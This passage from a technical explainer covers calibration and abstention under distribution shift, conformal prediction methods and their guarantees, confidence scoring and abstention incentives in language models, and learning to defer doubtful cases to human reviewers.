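| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | lower quartile | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but much less under severe corruption, because the temperature was fitted on clean images and blurry ones can need a higher one. Ensembles held up better, probably because separately trained networks disagree more on unfamiliar images, and averaging their predictions then lowers the confidence. A single network with twice as many filters didn't show this benefit, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement.

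The advantage of ensembles didn't extend to every task. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the categories that describe each example. The median ECE was 9.7% without correction, 10.0% for the ensemble and 11.3% after temperature scaling, so temperature scaling made calibration worse. Monte Carlo dropout did best, at 8.5%.

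### Prediction sets on altered ImageNet photographs

Conformal thresholds fail in much the same way. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated six networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target, then applied the same thresholds to altered versions of the dataset. These are their results for the most accurate of the six, a Vision Transformer.

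| Test images | Accuracy | LAC coverage | LAC set size | APS coverage | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 85% | 90% | 1.19 | 90% | 4.6 |
| New photographs, collected the same way | 74% | 81% | 1.22 | 88% | 9.1 |
| Added noise | 67% | 73% | 1.16 | 91% | 34.1 |
| Drawings, cartoons and other renditions | 57% | 58% | 0.95 | 84% | 27.5 |
| Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong | 43% | 49% | 1.20 | 80% | 16.4 |

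LAC and RAPS missed the coverage target on every altered dataset, for all six networks. The second row is the most worrying, because the people who collected those photographs were trying to reproduce the original dataset, and LAC's coverage still fell by nine percentage points. APS sometimes kept 90% coverage, but only with average sets of 21 to 253 labels. Fillioux and colleagues also found that APS kept its coverage best under shift, but its sets were larger.

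The size of the LAC sets was almost no help in detecting the drop in coverage. On drawings and cartoons, the average set shrank from 1.19 labels to 0.95 while coverage fell to 58%, so a user who took small sets as a sign of certainty would have become more confident as the classifier got worse.

### What has changed, and which guarantees survive

The dusty lens is a **change in inputs**, which statisticians call covariate shift. Blurry photographs become more common, but any given photograph still has the same chance of showing each animal. Scores that equalled the true probabilities for every input would stay correct, and Chow's rule would still make the best decision on each photograph. Ordinary calibration holds only on average over a particular mixture of photographs. The 95% accuracy at a score of 0.95 was an average of 98% and 77%, and that average changes when the mixture changes.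 Limits on selective risk and guarantees of overall coverage fail for the same reason.

In a **change in class frequencies**, some labels become more common, but the examples of each label look the same as before. If the user has set a separate threshold for each class, coverage within each class stays the same. The threshold for wolves, for example, depends only on calibration photographs of wolves, so how common wolves are doesn't matter. If every class has at least 90% coverage, any mixture of the classes does too. With one shared threshold, each class also keeps the coverage it had, but overall coverage can fall if a class with low coverage becomes more common.

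Miss rates and false-flag rates also stay the same when only the label frequencies change. Suppose a screen misses 5% of hazardous items and flags 2% of harmless ones. If hazardous items go from one in 1,000 to one in 100, neither rate changes, but the share of flags that are correct rises from 5% to 32%. The classifier's probabilities therefore need correcting. A user who knows the new frequencies can multiply each label's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to sum to one, provided the original probabilities were right. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to reweight a conformal calibration set.

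Separate thresholds need enough examples of every class. Kasa and Taylor tried them on a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for 11% of the images. With LAC and a ResNet-152, 43% of the species still had coverage below 90%, compared with 72% with a single threshold. Some of these shortfalls are due to chance, because the rare species also had very few test images. The guarantee also assumes that the examples within a class haven't changed, so it would no longer hold if a new family of toxins appeared among the hazardous orders.

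**Wholly new classes** make all three methods fail. If the camera photographs an animal that isn't on the list, every answer is wrong and no prediction set can contain the true label. When 10% of inputs belong to new classes, coverage can't exceed 90% even if every set contains all ten labels. A classifier can still be highly confident about such inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

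An adversary can search for inputs that a screen misses rather than draw them at random, so a low average miss rate gives little assurance. If each altered version of a hazardous item had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 versions would pass 64% of the time, and an adversary who learned from each failure could do better.

A guarantee is still possible if the adversary can make only certain alterations. For each calibration example, the developer finds the highest nonconformity score that any allowed alteration could give the true label, and sets the threshold from those worst-case scores. No allowed alteration of a new example can raise the true label's score above the worst case for that example, so coverage holds as long as the unaltered examples are exchangeable. The sets will be larger, and the guarantee doesn't cover alterations the developer didn't anticipate.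 *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers a different restriction, in which the sequence of alterations settles into a stable pattern.

### Reweighting the calibration set

For a change in inputs, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common an input is in use than it was in the calibration data. For the dusty lens, it is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a blurry photograph and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a sharp one. With a new input x, calibration example i gets the share

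w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

and the remaining share goes to an infinite score, which stands in for the new example's unknown one. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α.

The proof changes one step of the earlier argument. Suppose we know all n + 1 examples but not which of them is the new one. If they were exchangeable, each would have the same chance of being the new one. Here the chance is proportional to w, because an input four times as common in use as in the calibration data is more likely to be the new one. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, and it is at or below their 90% point at least 90% of the time. Replacing the unknown score with infinity can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

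In the dusty-lens example, labels with a score of at least 0.20 now account for only 77% of the weight. The cut-off has to fall to 0.025, which adds all the remaining labels to the set of every photograph scored at 0.60. Coverage returns to 90.5%, but 45% of the sets now contain all ten labels. Reweighting corrects the cut-off but does not improve the network's predictions on blurry photographs.

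Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting how much noise an aircraft wing makes from five measurements. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without shift and 82.2% after they made some inputs more common. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated ratio.

To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, which requires no labels for the new inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to the ratio. The test was favourable because each input had only five measurements and the shift had the same mathematical form as one of the two classifiers they tried. The other classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99. The ratio is much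 harder to estimate for photographs and DNA sequences, which have far more dimensions.

The method also requires that the relation between inputs and labels stay the same and that every kind of new input could have appeared in the calibration data. If a kind of photograph could never have appeared there, no weight can make up for its absence.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly approximated as (Σw)²/Σw². For the dusty lens, this gives 308 examples out of 1,000. The largest weight can be a misleading guide to this loss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of 21 in one small region and about 0.99 everywhere else. Guarantees that depend on the largest ratio treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller. But these ratios imply that the region holds about one calibration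 input in 2,000, so the effective size falls by 17% by the approximation above.

### Adjusting the target after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need to know how the data changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate used to set the threshold after every prediction:

new αₜ = old αₜ + γ(α − err)

Here α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size; they used 0.005. The term err is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't. With a 10% target, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so αₜ stays level when one set in ten misses.

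Whatever the data do, the average miss rate over T predictions differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. The proof needs only that αₜ can't run away. Once it falls below zero, the method returns every possible label, so it can't miss and αₜ rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the method misses and αₜ falls. The updates add up to γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, and since αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ, that difference is limited. With α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

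Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. A fixed 10% setting failed badly for some of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%.

This guarantee covers an average over time, so a method could meet it by returning every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. Gibbs and Candès also proved stronger results, but much of that theory needs assumptions that don't suit shifting data, as they acknowledge in their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). The method also needs the true label after every prediction, so it can't be used in a screen where true labels are obtained only for flagged items, because the misses are never discovered.

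### Bounding the loss of coverage

Someone who can't correct a shift may still be able to bound the loss of coverage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage can't fall by more than this distance between the old and new distributions of the nonconformity scores. For the dusty lens the distance is 0.21, which guarantees coverage of at least 69.5%, and the actual coverage is 77%. The distance between the distributions of the photographs themselves is 0.6, because the share of blurry ones rises from 20% to 80%. That guarantees coverage of only 30.5%, which is nearly useless.

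*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general bound for data that may drift continuously. Imagine swapping the new example with calibration example i. If the data are exchangeable, the joint distribution of the scores stays the same. Otherwise it moves by some total variation distance dᵢ, and the loss of coverage is at most the weighted sum

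w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ

where the user chooses the weights. If the lens gets dustier every day, last week's photographs resemble today's more than last year's do, so giving them more weight reduces the bound.

Users rarely know these distances, and estimating them without knowing the distributions is impractical. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance is often much smaller, and it suits the problem because coverage depends only on whether a score is below a threshold. For the dusty lens, though, both distances are 0.21. To benefit from either bound, the user needs some evidence about how much the data have changed.

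### Molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds

A recent test from chemistry shows how much the source of the calibration data matters. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, grouped molecules by scaffold, the core framework of rings to which other atoms attach. They trained boosted decision trees, not neural networks, on molecules with common scaffolds and tested them on molecules whose scaffolds appeared only once in the dataset. One task was to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat (its lipophilicity), and the other was to predict whether it crosses the blood-brain barrier.

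The models and test molecules stayed the same, and only the calibration set changed. For lipophilicity, with a 90% target, calibrating on held-out molecules with the training scaffolds gave 84.1% coverage, while calibrating on other molecules with new scaffolds gave 90.4%. A method for selecting promising molecules, meant to keep false selections to 20%, had a rate of 30% after calibration on the training scaffolds and 17% after calibration on new ones. Calibrating on new scaffolds met both targets, but it required labels for 428 such molecules, which a chemist exploring new scaffolds may not have.

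The blood–brain task didn't show the same failure. Coverage stayed above 90% with either calibration set, partly because the researchers replaced each empty prediction set with the top label. But the rarer class, molecules that don't cross the barrier, had only 79% coverage even in a random split with no shift. This can happen because the coverage guarantee applies only to the average across all molecules. When the researchers calibrated on new scaffolds, using a separate threshold for each class raised the rarer class's coverage from 87% to 94%.

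Srivastava and Kassetty also asked whether the models would abstain on unfamiliar molecules, as a user might hope. For each test molecule, they measured novelty (how little it resembles its closest training molecule) and local label variance (how much the labels differ among the ten most similar training molecules). For lipophilicity, the abstention score had a rank correlation of 0.31 with local variance and 0.18 with novelty. Controlling for local variance reduced the correlation with novelty from 0.18 to 0.07 for lipophilicity and from 0.16 to 0.05 for the blood–brain task.

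So the models mostly abstained where similar training molecules had conflicting labels. That is a sensible reason for doubt, but on lipophilicity the score gave too little weight to novelty, which was more closely related to prediction error (0.22) than local variance was (0.16). Conformal calibration couldn't correct this because it widened every predicted range by the same amount, which left the ranking unchanged.

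The two measures are hard to separate, because novel molecules have less similar neighbours, whose labels vary more. The study also covers only one kind of model and one way of splitting each dataset. Decision trees may be particularly bad at detecting when a molecule is far from the training data, and a neural network or a large ensemble might do better.

### Rejecting errors and unfamiliar inputs together

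If a classifier's confidence score doesn't track how unfamiliar an input is, a second test can measure familiarity, for example by the distance to the nearest training examples. The classifier then answers only when an input passes both this test and the usual confidence threshold.

Suppose the camera with the clean lens takes 1,000 photographs of animals on its list and 100 of unlisted animals, and the network scores half of the unlisted ones at 0.95. With the confidence threshold alone, it answers 750 photographs and gets 85 wrong, a selective risk of 11% instead of 5%. If a familiarity test also rejects 60% of the unlisted animals and 5% of the listed ones, regardless of their confidence scores, the network answers 685 photographs and gets about 53 wrong, a selective risk of 8%.

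Conformal prediction can guarantee the 5%. With 99 calibration photographs of listed animals, the rule is to reject a new photograph if it ranks among the five least familiar of the 100. This rejects 5% of listed animals on average, provided their photographs are exchangeable and there are no ties. The 60% has no such guarantee. It depends on how well the familiarity score separates new animals from listed ones, and measuring it requires examples of classes that nobody anticipated. Developers can test with classes they leave out of training, but they then have to assume that the unanticipated classes will be at least as easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

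## Confidence and abstention in language models, 2022 to 2026

A classifier gives its confidence in one label from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a softmax over its vocabulary gives the probability of each possible next token. These probabilities depend on how the answer is worded. A model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", which are equally right but get different probabilities. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to get a confidence score for the answer itself, regardless of wording.

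### Token, stated and sampled confidence

The simplest score is the **token probability**, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. If the model writes "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95, the score is 0.76. Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. This isn't a problem for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

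In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a score called P(True), which uses token probabilities to judge a finished answer:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The user subtracts the logit of the token "False" from that of "True" to get z, and computes 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

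**Stated confidence** needs no access to logits. The user asks the model for an answer and then for the probability that its answer is right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation that found these probabilities were often too high.

**Sampled confidence** measures agreement. The user asks the same question ten times, letting the model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. But different wordings of one answer would count as disagreement. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 with **semantic entropy**:

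1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model can make this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability P of each group, for example from its share of the samples.
4. Compute −Σ P · ln(P) over the groups. A higher value means more uncertainty.

Suppose that of ten sampled answers, eight are "Canberra" in three different wordings, which appear four, three and one times, and the other two are both "Sydney". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping by meaning gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30.

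Semantic entropy is designed to detect answers that the model makes up arbitrarily, which change from one sample to the next. It can't detect an error that the model repeats. If all ten samples were "Sydney", the entropy would be zero. Sampling also multiplies the computation by the number of samples.

### What post-training does to calibration

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

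Pretrained language models are often well calibrated, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model gives a group of texts a total probability of 0.6 but they make up only half the data, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the log loss, so training tends to close the gap. The image networks that Guo and colleagues tested also minimised the log loss but still became overconfident. Those networks trained on the same photographs hundreds of times, whereas pretraining repeats most text far less, which probably leaves less room for overfitting.

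Post-training puts no such pressure on a model to be calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect a year earlier, and adjusting a single temperature largely corrected it.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points between the stage that imitates example answers and the stage that trains on preferences, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, the two stages had almost the same calibration error, and their confidence scores separated right answers from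 wrong ones about equally well. Preference training had mostly inflated the scores without making their ranking of answers worse, so a user with labelled examples could correct most of the added overconfidence.

Post-training also affects how a model expresses confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while earlier versions did the opposite. It also examined a reward model, a network that scores answers during this training. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human raters had no preference for added certainty, but they marked down hedging.

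### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, to both phases of training. Their theory of pretraining covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern can predict. They expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. A pretrained model has learned that sentences about birthdays end in a date, so it gives one even for a person whose birthday was not in its training data.

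A model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. One of the nine was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Its developers also ask models to state their confidence and report the calibration error, but the main score is accuracy.

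Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores zero. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (Their 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match the formula.)

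This is Chow's rule with an abstention loss of c = 1 − t. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses one point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points, so an abstention loses 1 − t times as much as a wrong answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, tested whether such scoring would favour a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The test used 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The figures for right and wrong answers are percentages of all questions, and those for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns give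 the average score when the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to one point per error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check | Score | Score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

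The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models but lowered accuracy for all four. A developer would adopt it under the stated penalty but reject it on accuracy alone. The check also missed many repeated errors. A quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave after passing it were wrong.

### Objections to the argument

The experiment shows which scoring rule would favour the check, but not that existing tests caused the guessing or that developers would produce more cautious models if the tests changed. Another plausible cause is that raters prefer unhedged answers and reward models score them higher, which new benchmark scoring wouldn't change.

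With harsh penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues take the negative scores as evidence of overconfidence and recommend testing with a range of penalties, including zero. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstention leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

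It also isn't clear that models apply a threshold they are given. The four large models did abstain more as t rose, but when Moon tested the smaller open models at several thresholds, the wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter threshold slightly reduced abstention. One model gave inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, declining some of them at a low threshold and answering them at a higher one.

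One possible reason is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. Moon therefore told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. At least some of them therefore seem to have trouble applying the threshold as well as estimating confidence, which a test that reports only how often a model abstains would not show.

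Some questions have no right answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 then-current models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Both results are consistent with the idea that rewarding correct final answers trains models to answer every question, though neither isolates that cause.

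### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing for the same reason as the tests. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues also ask the model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and use the reward

a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

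p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, the property that makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. That maximum is p², so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.3, the average reward is 0.09 for stating 0.3 and −0.27 for stating 0.9.

The reward above can be derived from the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. Multiplying their scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, and leaves the incentives unchanged. If the model answers whenever q exceeds t, its average score over t from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives the reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this averaging to derive its reward, so that a single trained model can serve users with different thresholds.

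A proper scoring rule guarantees calibration only if training finds the best possible model. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), which applies a similar idea to long texts, points out that a model close to the optimum has no such guarantee. Training can also produce useless confidence estimates. Moon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to state its estimated probability of being right, using imitation of target values rather than reinforcement learning. In two of three runs, the model learned to state 29% for nearly every answer, which greatly reduced its overconfidence but gave the user no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

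Training a model to decide when to abstain is no easier. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when it was also asked to keep its reply short, it answered 93% of questions at 0.75.

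The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and use a separate component to decide whether to release its answer. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. As the separate component, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were right, then calibrated its scores on another 500. Compared with a calibrated P(True), it raised the answer rate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among answers from 23% to 14.5%. Training the model itself to abstain, using reinforcement learning, gave no consistent gain. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, for which they hadn't recalibrated the component, it still beat P(True) but scored lower than abstaining on every question.

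### Conformal methods for text

Conformal prediction can't list every possible answer and test each one, because a model could write too many. In 2024 Victor Quach and colleagues built the prediction set by sampling:

1. Sample an answer, and drop it if its quality score is too low or it nearly repeats an earlier one.
2. Add it to the set otherwise.
3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold, or after a maximum number of samples.

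Learn then Test sets the thresholds using labelled prompts. It guarantees that, for all but a share δ of calibration sets, at least a chosen share of new prompts will get a set containing an acceptable answer. Generating several answers takes more computing time, and the user has to find the acceptable one among them. The chosen share may also be impossible to achieve. If 20 samples contain an acceptable answer for only 85% of prompts, no stopping rule limited to 20 samples can achieve 90%.

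Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, also in 2024, kept a single answer but deleted its doubtful parts. The procedure works on longer texts, such as a short biography:

1. Split each calibration text into separate claims, and give every claim a confidence score, for example how often other samples support it.
2. Have people mark each claim true or false.
3. For each text, record the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims.
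4. Set the threshold from these numbers as in split conformal prediction, where α is now the accepted share of texts that keep a false claim.
5. In a new text, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

The method deletes claims that score below a threshold. If the new text is exchangeable with the calibration texts, the remaining claims are all true with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a new text has five claims scored at 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, of which only the fourth is false. The method deletes the false claim and two true ones. It could have safely kept the claim at 0.80, but the same threshold is also used for texts whose false claims score higher. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that the method kept most of the original text with guarantees of 80% to 90%. With a weak score or a strict target, the method may delete every claim, and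 an empty text counts as correct.

A conformal rule can also withhold whole answers. The usual version limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. As Terven and colleagues note, this differs from the error rate among the answers given, which can be much higher, as it can with single-label prediction sets.

### Language models that score cases from 0 to 1

Developers also use language models as ordinary classifiers by asking them to score, from 0 to 1, how likely a message is to be fraudulent or, in one method for screening DNA orders, how likely a protein is to be a toxin. Such a score is a stated confidence. A score of 0.8 may represent an 80% chance, or it may only indicate that the case looks fairly serious.

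Developers can correct a language model's confidence scores in the same way as any other classifier's. They run the model on labelled cases that were not used to write the prompt, then fit a correction such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Terven and colleagues apply Platt scaling to z, the logit difference from which P(True) is computed. If the fitted correction multiplied z by 0.4 and subtracted 1, a raw score of 0.99 would become 0.70, and a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.47.

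The correction can make a large difference. Moon used P(True) to decide which of OLMo 3's answers to release at t = 0.75, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The raw scores gave an average of −0.89 points per question. Correcting them with 100 labelled examples raised the average to −0.04, using 200 raised it to +0.02, and using 2,540 raised it to +0.04. Most of the improvement therefore needed only about 200 examples, although this was one model on trivia questions, where right and wrong answers were both common.

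The labelled cases also have to resemble the ones the model will be used on. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if they had abstained on all of them. A single extra line in the prompt can change a model's decisions, so a developer who rewrites the prompt or switches to a new version of the model should calibrate again. If the model gives its confidence as one of only a few round numbers, many cases will tie, and a threshold has to pass or flag all the tied cases together.

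## Passing doubtful cases to people, 2018 to 2026

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every abstention. When a classifier instead passes the case to a person, which researchers call deferral, the loss varies from case to case. The person needs time, sometimes gets the case wrong, and may do worst on the cases that are also hard for the classifier.

### The cost of a fallible reviewer

Suppose every error costs 1, whether the machine or the reviewer makes it, and one review costs c. Over a batch of cases,

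total cost = machine errors on answered cases + reviewer errors on deferred cases + c × number of deferred cases

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) minimises the average of this loss and also allows errors to differ in severity. If the reviewer is wrong with probability e and consulting them adds a penalty c, the average loss from deferring is e + c. Under Chow's rule with that penalty, the classifier should defer when its probability of being right, p, is below 1 − e − c.

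Suppose a classifier has calibrated scores for 1,000 cases, with 500 at 0.99, 200 at 0.90, 150 at 0.80 and 150 at 0.60. Each error adds 1 to the total loss, and each review adds 0.02. The last two columns give the total loss with a reviewer who is right 95% or 80% of the time.

| Defer below | Deferred | Machine errors | Review time | Total, 95% reviewer | Total, 80% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
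| never defer | 0 | 115 | 0 | 115 | 115 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 55 | 3 | 65.5 | 88 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 25 | 6 | 46 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 115 |
| always defer | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 220 |

The best threshold in the table is 0.95 with the better reviewer and 0.70 with the worse one. The break-even scores from the formula are 0.93 and 0.78. An operator who kept the threshold at 0.95 after the reviewer's accuracy fell to 80% would pay for 500 reviews and do no better than the machine alone.

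Deferring doubtful cases to people works only as well as the reviewers do on those cases, and their accuracy there can be far below their usual accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of deciding whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras show an animal. Individual volunteers had labelled such photographs with 96% accuracy. On photographs that a classifier had deferred, participants in the experiment were right only 58% of the time without any help. The gap is too large to ignore, even though the two groups were different people and the researchers had picked deferred photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly half.

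### Deferring where the person does better

A single threshold makes sense if the reviewer is equally good at every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a program that often misses melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. Their method, learning to defer, accounts for the reviewer's accuracy on different cases. They showed that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input.

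Mozannar and Sontag prove that deferring whenever q is at least p gives the fewest errors, where q is the probability that the reviewer is right about the input. If review carries a penalty c, then q − c has to be at least p. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about one scan and the doctor has a 60% chance, while on a second scan the model's chance is 90% and the doctor's is 99%. A confidence threshold would defer the first scan before the second, but only the second benefits from review. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a difference of this kind in practice, with radiologists better at diagnosing cirrhosis of the liver and the model better at diagnosing early fibrosis.

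To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output for deferral, much as Deep Gamblers does for abstention. The loss for one example is

loss = −ln(p_y) − [reviewer was right] · ln(p_d)

where p_y is the softmax score of the true label, p_d is the score for deferral, and the bracket is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. The best possible network divides each label's true probability by 1 + q, and gives deferral a score of q/(1 + q). With two labels at 0.7 and 0.3 and q = 0.6, the scores are 0.44 and 0.19 for the labels and 0.375 for deferral, so the network answers. With q = 0.8 they become 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, and it defers.

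A developer could instead train a classifier and a separate model of the reviewer, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this works if both models are good enough. But a simple classifier may not be able to learn every case well, and training the two together can focus it on the cases that the reviewer gets wrong. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks realizable consistency, which means that minimising it may not produce an error-free system even when some network of the chosen design would.

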